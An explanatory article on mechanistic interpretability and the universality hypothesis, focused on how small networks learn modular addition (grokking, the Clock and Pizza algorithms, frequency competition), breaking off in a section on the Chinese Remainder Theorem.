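# The algorithms small neural networks learn, and how far the findings generalise

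## Background: networks, circuits and the claim that networks learn alike

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the function does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody specifies the method, so the people who train the network usually don't know how it works, even though they can read every number. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover the method from the numbers.

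*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this as natural science in reverse. A physicist observes a phenomenon and looks for the equations behind it, whereas an interpretability researcher already has the equations and runs experiments to understand what they do.

The most complete explanations of neural networks so far are of very small ones. Whether these explanations hold for any other network is a separate question, and discussing it requires some vocabulary.

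### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron multiplies each of its several inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most popular such function, according to the *Multilayer Perceptrons* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the larger of its input and 0.

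For a neuron with weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 1, the inputs 4 and 1 give the sum 8 − 3 + 1 = 6, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The inputs 1 and 2 give 2 − 6 + 1 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The outputs 6 and 0 are the neuron's activations on those two pairs of inputs. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations depend on the input.

A layer is a row of neurons that all read the same inputs, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of layers. In the notation of *Neural Networks*, a university lesson, a small one computes

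$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_1 + b_1), \qquad z = hW_2 + b_2,$$

where $x$ is the input, the $W$s hold weights and the $b$s hold biases. The numbers in $z$ are the logits: one score for each possible answer, the highest being the network's choice. ReLU is essential here. Without it the two steps multiply out to $xW_1W_2 + b_1W_2 + b_2$, which is a single linear step with different numbers in it, and further layers would add nothing.

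Training starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. Gradient descent works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, changes every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times. Researchers often add weight decay, which shrinks each weight a little towards zero at every step, so a weight stays large only if that helps keep the loss low. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, most importantly the starting weights, so researchers can train a different network with the same method by changing only the seed.

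### Inside a transformer

Large language models are transformers, and so are several of the best-studied small networks. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (or, in a toy task, symbols). The embedding converts each token into a list of numbers, which starts a running total at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Every later part of the network reads from it and adds its output to it.

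Attention heads copy information between positions. If $x_j$ is the running total at position $j$, a head adds to position $i$ the quantity

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The number $A_{ij}$ is the fraction of the head's attention at position $i$ that goes to position $j$, so for each $i$ these numbers sum to 1. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from can be studied separately from what it copies. The MLPs in a transformer, by contrast, process each position separately. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the running total into logits, which in a language model correspond to the possible next tokens, one logit per token.

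A transformer with no layers has only an embedding and an unembedding, so it can only guess the next token from the current one ("Obama" after "Barack"). Adding one layer of attention heads lets earlier tokens adjust that guess. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, partly because they had had much less success understanding MLPs. GPT-3, the large model they use for comparison, has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLPs.

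### Features, circuits and toy networks

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. The simplest such direction is a single neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, put features at the centre of their study of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Their examples include curve detectors, neurons that each respond to a curved edge with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which is a reason to look for features in directions and not only in single neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, count something as a feature only if changing it also changes the behaviour connected with the property.

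A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. For example, the curve detectors get much of their input from simpler curve detectors one stage earlier, through a 5-by-5 grid of weights for each pair. The positive weights in the grid lie along the curve when the two detectors have the same orientation, and the weights are negative when the orientations are opposite. So the later neuron adds up small pieces of curve that line up and subtracts those that don't.

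A toy network is small enough, and its task simple enough, that researchers can hope to explain all of its behaviour from its weights. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) point out in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the case for studying toy networks depends on whether different networks arrive at similar solutions. If they do, lessons from small networks will transfer to the models that people use. Otherwise, the effort would be better spent on automated tools that work on those models directly.

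### Kinds of evidence

Correct answers are poor evidence of how a network computes them, because a table of memorised sums and a procedure for adding can give the same answer to every question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish an explanation that reproduces a network's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's own. Only the second kind shows which algorithm the network runs. Researchers have three main ways of examining the intermediate steps.

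The most direct method is to read the weights, as in the curve example. Olah and colleagues also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, from their understanding alone, and the result behaved much like the trained original. But reading weights quickly gets hard. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another neuron with five, one weight stands for 25 possible connections. Even for the curve detectors, the researchers could not explain the role of many small weights.

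Probing takes less work. A probe is a simple model that a researcher trains to read some property off a network's activations, such as the part of speech of a word or the position of a piece on a board. High accuracy on new examples is evidence that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose a network receives two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$. One hidden neuron holds $a$, another holds $b$, and the output weights on them are 1 and 0. A probe on the hidden layer recovers $b$ perfectly, yet $b$ has no effect on the output. Real networks can also carry unused information left over from earlier processing.

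Barez and colleagues list other ways a probe can mislead. It may pick up something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech, and a complicated enough probe can find patterns in noise. One check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. If it does only slightly worse, the original good score reflects the power of the probe more than what the network contains.

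To find out whether a network uses something, researchers have to intervene. In ablation, they remove or overwrite part of the computation and see what breaks. Patching is a form of ablation that takes the replacement values from the same network's run on a different input. In the made-up case, setting the second neuron to zero changes nothing, while setting the first to zero destroys the answer. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers overwrite everything else. Results are seldom so clean outside toy networks. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. A null result is also ambiguous, because another part of the network may do the same job once the original part is removed.

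### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is the claim that similar networks trained on similar data form similar features and circuits. In an early test, reported in *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design from four random starts. The four were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%.

Li and colleagues compared networks by their neurons' behaviour rather than their weights, because shuffling the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. They paired each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activations correlated with it most strongly over a large set of images. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. Some features therefore turned up reliably, while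 others had no single-neuron counterpart in the other network. Sometimes a group of neurons in one network covered the same range of patterns as a group in another, although no individual neurons matched between the groups.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues generalised this into the claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They had seen curve detectors in several image classifiers of different design, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but called this evidence anecdotal. They also considered correlations between features insufficient, because a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies will correlate strongly even though they detect different things. They thought a proper demonstration would require finding matching features over several layers of many models, then showing that the weights between those features follow the same pattern.

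"Similar" can mean more than one thing here, and much of the later disagreement depends on which meaning is used. In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish two claims. Weak universality says that networks converge on the same algorithm, possibly with different internal representations. Strong universality says that the representations also converge. Suppose two networks both add numbers by rotation around a circle, but as the input runs through all its values, one goes round its circle once and the other goes round five times. That pair would support weak universality and count against strong universality. Chughtai and colleagues made nearly the same distinction three years earlier, and warned that if only the weak claim holds, interpreting one network is not enough to understand the others. Barez and colleagues judge that the weak claim has decent support from recurring circuits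 and attention patterns. The strong claim rests mostly on numerical measures of similarity that recent studies have found fragile.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compares networks by more than their algorithms and representations, including when in training a mechanism appears and where in the network it sits. Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, using nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared at about the same time in nearly all the models, around 1,000 training steps or roughly 2 billion tokens, but their position varied a good deal more. The larger models also developed them earlier and more strongly. Trott measured where the heads attend, which doesn't show what they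 do for the model. Even for one of the simplest kinds of attention head, then, whether networks are alike depends on which property is compared.

### Steps of generalisation

A finding about one trained network can be generalised in seven ways. Each way changes something that tests of the others may have held fixed, so each needs its own evidence.

1. A new seed. Only the random choices change. Equal accuracy proves little even here: the four image classifiers scored within 0.2 percentage points of one another and still differed in some of their features.
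2. A new architecture. An MLP used alone has no attention heads, so a finding about heads cannot carry over to it as stated. The algorithm might, but a researcher has to look for it afresh in whatever parts the new network has.
3. A new task. An algorithm may exploit something peculiar to its task. Addition on a clock face suits rotation because both wrap around and neither depends on order. Shuffling a pack of cards does depend on order, and turning a circle cannot reproduce that.
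4. Larger scale. A bigger network has room for several methods side by side, or for spare copies of one, and either makes an ablation harder to interpret.
5. Natural data. On a toy task researchers can often check every input. Addition that wraps around at 113 has just 12,769 pairs of numbers. Nobody can list all possible sentences, so the evidence comes from samples, and a network trained on text may get by with many overlapping rules of thumb where the toy task has one exact rule.
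6. A different way of finding the solution. Gradient descent moves in small steps from a random start, and weight decay favours small weights. Networks that agree across all the changes above may agree because they share a training method. Systems that arose in some other way, by evolutionary search for instance, are the means of telling the influence of the task from the influence of the training.
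7. Any possible mind. No experiment can draw a fair sample from this population. Trott points out that nobody can yet say what a representative sample of language models would be, and they are a tiny corner of it. A conclusion about all minds would need an argument that the task leaves no alternative, and a collection of examples, however long, isn't one.

The steps are listed roughly in order of ambition, but a finding that generalises at a later step may still fail to generalise at an earlier one. For example, an attention circuit could recur in transformers of every size and have no counterpart in any MLP. Weak universality can also hold without strong universality at any step. A new seed may preserve the algorithm but change the representation, as with the two circles.

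## Modular addition: the algorithm a small transformer learned

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. The sum of two numbers modulo 12 is the remainder after dividing their ordinary sum by 12. Clocks work this way, so five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The 12 is called the modulus.

The network receives each number as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3. It is trained on some cells of the addition table, with their answers, and then tested on the rest.

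### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables like this for a range of operations. In their most striking run, on division modulo 97, the network trained on half the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved for 100,000 steps, then rose to near-perfect at close to a million. They called this late jump grokking.

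The length of the delay depends on the settings. The researchers left weight decay out of the division run to show how late the jump can come. On another of their tasks, adding weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most other changes they tried. On some tables, the networks never generalised within the time allowed. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network memorised its examples but failed to generalise even with 95% of the table to learn from. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and found ways to remove it from arithmetic tasks.

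Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found that the numbers lay around a circle. They didn't work out how the network used the circle.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 113. The network had four attention heads and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons. It read three tokens (*a*, *b* and an equals sign) and gave its answer at the equals sign. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. It soon got every training pair right, but accuracy on the other 70% stayed low until about epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

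### Addition by rotation

The numbers 0 to 112 can be pictured as evenly spaced points on a circle, with $a$ at the angle $2\pi a/113$. Adding $b$ means rotating by a further $2\pi b/113$. Sums above 112 wrap around automatically, because a full turn leads back to the start.

The numbers can also go round the circle more than once. At frequency $k$ they go round $k$ times, and the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Since 113 is prime, no two numbers land on the same point. Only 56 frequencies are meaningfully different, because frequency $113-k$ is the mirror image of frequency $k$.

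According to Nanda and colleagues, the network uses a handful of these frequencies and does the following.

1. The embedding turns $a$ into $x_a = \cos(w_k a)$ and $y_a = \sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of its point on each circle, and turns $b$ into $x_b$ and $y_b$ in the same way.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these coordinates together and combine the products into the coordinates of the sum:

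$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = x_a x_b - y_a y_b$$

$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = y_a x_b + x_a y_b$$

3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights turn the result back by the angle of $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

4. The network adds up these values over its frequencies, and the total is the logit for $c$.

(One online copy of the paper misprints the first formula, with $\cos(w_k a)$ where $\cos(w_k b)$, written $x_b$ here, should be. The example below is a check on the version given here.)

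A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so step 3 gives 1 exactly when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113. This step needs no further multiplication of inputs because, for a fixed $c$, $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants that the network can store as weights.

Step 2 is the difficult one because a layer of weights can only add. An attention head can multiply, because it scales what it copies from each token by the fraction of its attention on that token. If that fraction depends on the inputs, the result contains products. Two of this network's four heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two have attention patterns that cancel, so together they just copy the sines and cosines forward and make them larger. The MLP has to compute the remaining products.

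### An example modulo 7

If $a=3$, $b=5$ and the modulus is 7, the ordinary sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°.

The number 3 has the coordinates (−0.901, 0.434), cosine first, and 5 has (−0.223, −0.975). The formulas in step 2 give

$$\cos: (-0.901)(-0.223) - (0.434)(-0.975) = 0.62$$

$$\sin: (0.434)(-0.223) + (-0.901)(-0.975) = 0.78$$

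which is the point where 1 sits on the circle. Scoring the seven possible answers at frequency 1, and then doing the same at frequencies 2 and 3, gives this table.

| Answer *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
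| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but the neighbouring answers, 0 and 2, come close at 0.62. At the other frequencies, different wrong answers come close. When the scores from all three frequencies are added, every wrong answer gets −0.5.

With modulus 113, a single frequency does much worse. At frequency 14, an answer wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn of 113. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If the network's five frequencies count equally, that answer totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one. The network does well enough with these five, although using all 56 would separate the answers perfectly, as in the table.

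### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves using a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Describing a list with no pattern takes all the frequencies, but describing the embedding took only six of the 56. Five of those mattered later in the network: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which the researchers call the key frequencies. The attention patterns and neuron activations were also periodic. The logits, as a function of the two inputs, had 20 sizeable wave components out of 12,769. Rotation is therefore a good guess, but a periodic network might still combine its waves in some other way.

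They then examined the weights that lead from the MLP to the logits, a 113 by 512 matrix. The logits could depend on up to 113 independent combinations of neurons through these weights, but ten combinations reproduce nearly the whole matrix, with an error under 0.55% of its norm. The ten form pairs, with a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The algorithm predicts that each combination is a multiple of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, which accounts for between 93% and 98% of the variation in each. A weighted sum of five terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits, across about 1.4 million values.

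For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using only sines and cosines of one key frequency and their pairwise products explained more than 85% of the neuron's variation. Each of these neurons had output weights with the same frequency. So the network keeps its five circles largely separate, with a group of neurons for each.

The ablations are the most convincing evidence. A network that gives all 113 answers equal probability has a loss of about 4.73, and the trained network's loss on unseen pairs was 0.00000024. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. Removing the ten combinations from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing, while keeping only those ten gave half the intact network's loss. The five key frequencies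 are therefore both necessary and sufficient, and most of the rest of the network seems to be slight noise.

This explanation was incomplete. The formula fitted 79 neurons poorly. A direct path that bypasses the MLP also had a small effect. Removing it roughly quadrupled the tiny loss but didn't change accuracy. More importantly, the researchers got the neurons' formulas by fitting them to the neurons' activations. The fit shows that the neurons multiply waves, but doesn't explain how a ReLU, which only sets negative numbers to zero, can do this.

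Four more networks trained from other seeds passed the same tests, each with its own set of three or four key frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. In the universality debate, this counts as the same algorithm with a different representation. Nanda and colleagues reported variants of the algorithm in every network they trained successfully with weight decay, including some with two layers or other moduli. Other researchers have since argued that some networks use a different algorithm.

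### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they used two measures to track how much of it was present earlier in training. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only the key frequencies and a constant, so it falls as the rotation algorithm starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing the key frequencies from the logits. A memorised table is spread over all the frequencies, so removing five of them has little effect on it. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to depend on rotation, even for examples it had already memorised.

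Up to about epoch 1,400 the network memorised. Training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss stayed high.

The circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. During this period, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but training loss and test loss stayed flat, so those two measures alone would not have revealed the change.

The researchers call the last phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, "cleanup". Weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, and test loss dropped only then. The sudden jump in accuracy therefore came after the network had built the general method, when the memorised solution stopped interfering with it.

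Weight decay matters because rotation can fit the training data with smaller weights than memorisation can. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never grokked and excluded loss didn't rise. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could take its place. With 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalised without a delay, and with 20% or less it failed to generalise in 40,000 epochs. The researchers tentatively suggest that memorisation needs larger weights with every added example, while the weights needed for rotation stay the same size. On this account, grokking happens at intermediate amounts of data, where rotation needs only slightly smaller weights than memorisation.

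Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, demonstrate cleanup on an even simpler task with an obvious solution. Their network reads thirty binary digits and must determine whether the first three contain an odd number of 1s. At first it has large weights on all thirty digits. Most of the weights then move smoothly towards the general solution, and test accuracy rises sharply when weight decay removes the last connections to the 27 irrelevant digits. They trained over a thousand such networks. With too little weight decay a network only memorised, with more it grokked, with more still it generalised straight away, and with too much it learned nothing.

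Computing the two loss measures requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got by analysing the finished network. They could explain the jump afterwards, but they say they have no general way to predict when one will come.

### Why training produces this algorithm

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give the fullest explanation so far of why gradient descent, starting from random weights, arrives at a trigonometric algorithm. They studied MLPs with one hidden layer, where all the multiplication has to happen in the neurons. Their main experiments used 512 ReLU neurons, a modulus of 23 and the complete addition table as training data.

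After training, each neuron's input weights form a cosine wave of a single frequency, $\cos(wa + \phi)$, where the phase $\phi$ is how far the wave is shifted. The neuron's output weights form a wave of the same frequency with a phase of $2\phi$. This doubling held almost exactly across the network.

Algebra shows what the doubling is for. Suppose that a neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU. It adds the waves for $a$ and $b$, squares the total, and multiplies by its output weight for answer $c$. Squaring is a way to multiply, since $(u+v)^2$ contains the product $2uv$. Up to a constant, the neuron adds to the logit for $c$

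$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big[\cos(w(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(wc+2\phi) + \cos(w(a+b+c)+4\phi)\Big].$$

The first term in the square brackets is the score from the rotation algorithm. It doesn't contain $\phi$, because the output phase of $2\phi$ has cancelled the phase that came in. The other two terms are noise and still depend on $\phi$. If many neurons share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly around the circle, the noise terms sum to zero while the useful terms add up. He and colleagues found this even spread of phases, with all 11 frequencies present and neurons of similar strength.

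Pearce and colleagues prove that five evenly spaced neurons at one frequency are enough to cancel the noise exactly when the activation function is squaring. They also trained a five-neuron ReLU network on addition modulo 67, with the inputs already represented as points on a circle. It had 20 trained weights and got every answer right.

The factor in front of the brackets depends on the difference between the two inputs, and can make a frequency's contribution very weak for some pairs. He et al. prove that when all frequencies are equally represented, the total has a peak at the right answer and two false peaks, at $2a$ and $2b$, that rise half as far above the rest. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the right answer 1 scores 2.5 in suitable units, 6 and 3 score 0.75, and the rest score −1. The right answer still scores highest, but by a smaller margin than in the ideal version of the algorithm.

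Real networks of this kind mostly use ReLU instead of squaring. ReLU equals $x/2 + |x|/2$. The $x/2$ term cancels across neurons with evenly spread phases, and $|x|$ resembles $x^2$ in treating positive and negative inputs alike. To test whether squaring is a fair substitute, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions, leaving the weights unchanged. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $|x|$, $x^2$ and $x^4$, but fell to about 4%, roughly the level of guessing, with $x$ and $x^3$, which lack this symmetry. This largely explains how a ReLU neuron can multiply.

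### How a neuron ends up with one frequency

A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency in small amounts. For one frequency in one neuron, let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be its magnitude in the input and output weights, and let $D = 2\phi - \psi$, where $\psi$ is the output phase. $D$ measures how far the phases are from the doubled relationship. While all the weights are small, training by very small steps follows approximately

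$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = -p\left(4\beta - \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D,$$

where $p$ is the modulus. If the phases nearly match, $\cos D$ is close to 1 and both magnitudes grow. If they are badly mismatched, $\cos D$ is negative and the magnitudes shrink until the phases have come round. The third equation pulls $D$ towards zero, provided that $\alpha$ isn't more than twice $\beta$. And since the growth rates contain the magnitudes themselves, a frequency that is already larger grows faster.

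He and colleagues describe this as a competition between frequencies, and as a lottery whose tickets are the starting weights. The frequencies don't hinder one another at this stage, though, because each one's equations contain no other frequency. One gets so far ahead that the rest become negligible, because it starts with a good phase, a large magnitude, or both. If transformers behave like these simpler networks, this would explain why a new seed gives new key frequencies.

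The proofs cover less than the experiments. They assume squaring neurons, small starting weights and training on the complete table. Under those conditions, He and colleagues prove that a neuron that starts with one frequency keeps it through the early part of training. They also prove that its phases line up, though only for a simplified version of the equations that ignores approximation errors. For neurons that start with many frequencies, they prove that the frequency with the best-matched phases very probably comes to dominate if all the starting magnitudes are equal. Their evidence for the effect of unequal magnitudes comes from simulation.

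For ReLU networks, the single frequencies, the doubled phases and their even spread have been observed but not proved. The one theorem about ReLU shows that, if a neuron already has the right form, a training step reinforces its frequency and pushes only weakly into multiples of it, by an amount that shrinks with the square of the multiple. Squaring makes the mathematics tractable, but networks that use it often train badly because a few neurons grow much faster than the others and dominate the output, whereas ReLU networks reliably learn the clean pattern.

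The proofs assume the complete table, so they don't directly cover grokking. To study that, He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs with weight decay. They too report three stages, somewhat different from the earlier ones. In the transformer, the total size of the weights was already falling while the circuit formed. In the MLP, it kept growing while test loss dropped fastest, and shrank only in a long final stage of slow improvement. In both accounts, weight decay removes the unneeded frequencies, though the timing seems to depend on the set-up.

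### Structure before the jump

The transformer appeared not to use the key frequencies until it had finished memorising the training data. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, a March 2026 study by Swaroop, suggests that these frequencies are present earlier in ReLU networks. Swaroop trained MLPs with 256 hidden neurons on 30% of the pairs modulo 97, using 15 seeds, and saved each network when it first got 99% of its training examples right. At that point, the networks scored 0% on unseen pairs.

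Swaroop then extracted the strongest frequency and its phases from each neuron, threw away the rest of the weights, and built a new network from perfect waves with those frequencies and phases. The rebuilt networks scored 85% on the unseen pairs without further training. Applying the same procedure to random weights gave about 1%, which is chance, so the procedure doesn't create the solution by itself.

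The effect was even larger in networks that never grokked. When 30% of the selected training labels were deliberately wrong, the finished networks got 0.4% of unseen pairs right, and their rebuilt versions got 95.8%.

Some of that success comes from simplifying the rebuilt networks, which give every neuron equal strength and have no biases. When Swaroop kept the strengths and biases the networks had learned by the time of memorisation, the rebuilt versions scored only 37% to 63%, depending on the amount of label noise. Like a successful probe, the rebuilding result shows only that the frequencies and phases are present at that point, when the network's own answers are all wrong. It is therefore compatible with the transformer result, which measured how much the key frequencies contributed to the output.

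Swaroop found input weights close to square waves, which switch abruptly between a high and a low value, whereas earlier work had described smooth cosines. This may be a difference of degree, because a square wave is a cosine plus smaller waves at odd multiples of its frequency, and He and colleagues saw small components at three and five times the main frequency in their ReLU networks' input weights. The relationship between the phases also held. Swaroop's networks have separate input weights for $a$ and $b$, and the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases. When the input phases are the same, this is the doubling rule.

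Networks with three other activation functions also followed this rule, but those with tanh, an S-shaped function, followed it only up to half a turn. The original tanh networks had learned the task almost perfectly, but rebuilding them in the same way gave accuracy no better than chance. Swaroop concludes that the tanh networks use a somewhat different algorithm but does not identify it.

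## Modular addition: do different networks learn the same algorithm?

Nanda and colleagues found some version of rotation in every network they trained successfully with weight decay. In the same year, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that a small change to the transformer leads to a different algorithm. If so, even weak universality fails on this simple task, because networks with the same training data and perfect accuracy would use different methods, not just different frequencies. Another research group has since argued that the difference is superficial.

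### Clock and Pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 80% of the addition table modulo 59. Their Model B had ordinary attention. In Model A, they fixed the attention so that every head always gives equal weight to both numbers. A head with fixed attention can only add the two embeddings, so the MLP has to do all the multiplying.

Both models got every unseen pair right, and both arranged the numbers around circles. Zhong and colleagues call the rotation algorithm the Clock, and concluded that Model B uses it. They call Model A's algorithm the Pizza. At a single frequency, the two algorithms give answer $c$ the logits

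$$Q^{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q^{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The Clock adds two angles, while the Pizza takes the midpoint between two points on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock. The midpoint between 12 and 4 lies in the same direction, but nearer the centre. The midpoint between 10 and 6 is on the opposite side, towards 8 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, as if the disc were cut into slices.

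In coordinates, the midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The angle here is only half of what the network needs, and a negative factor in front moves the point to the opposite side of the circle. Absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, fix both problems. They remove the sign, and $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ stays within about 0.17 of $\cos 2t$, which doubles the angle. Real networks combine more terms. In one network that Zhong and colleagues analysed weight by weight, the computation for a single circle used 44 neurons.

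The size of the factor in front remains, and it equals the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so a Pizza with one circle can't distinguish the two pairs, even though their sums differ. With modulus 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but at frequency 1 a pair 29 apart has a factor of only 0.027. Using several circles helps because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

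Any network that simply adds the two points before passing them to its neurons has this weakness. The networks that He and colleagues analysed do this, and the formula for their squaring neurons contains the factor $\cos^2(w(a-b)/2)$, which is the square of the Pizza algorithm's factor.

### Telling the two apart

The two formulas make different predictions, and Zhong and colleagues turned these into two measures.

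Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit changes when the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ are nudged. A Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the effects are the same and the measure is close to 1. A Clock multiplies the coordinates of one embedding by those of the other, so the effect of nudging $a$ depends on where $b$ is. Model A scored 0.99 and Model B scored 0.33.

Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to how much it varies across all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference determines the logit, as in the Pizza algorithm. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85.

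They also deleted everything from the embedding except one circle. Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for pairs at certain distances, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on the distance. In these single-circle tests, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in Model A's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. When they kept three circles, Model A got 91.4% right and Model B got 100%.

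Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary and fixed attention in varying proportions to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks with more ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock. The switch from Pizza to Clock was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed a higher proportion of ordinary attention to make it. But even fully ordinary attention doesn't guarantee a Clock. At a width of 1,024, after several tries, they trained a network with fully ordinary attention that was a Pizza by both measures.

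These results describe a minority of the networks. The embeddings counted as circular in only 34% of the one-layer transformers and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the other embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same abstract procedure. The paper models this procedure on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a calculation with a large modulus into separate calculations with smaller ones.

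For example, 91 is 7 × 13, so 45 and 56 can be added modulo 91 using their remainders after division by 7 and by 13. The remainders after division by 7 are 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The remainders after division by 13 are 6 and 4, which add up to 10. The only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. This is the right answer, since 45 + 56 = 101 = 91 + 10. The theorem guarantees exactly one such number as long as the small moduli have no common factor.

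Mathematicians call each of these lists a coset. A neuron can pick out a coset with a wave. Modulo 91, a wave of frequency 13 repeats every seven numbers, so it peaks at all the numbers that leave a particular remainder when divided by 7.

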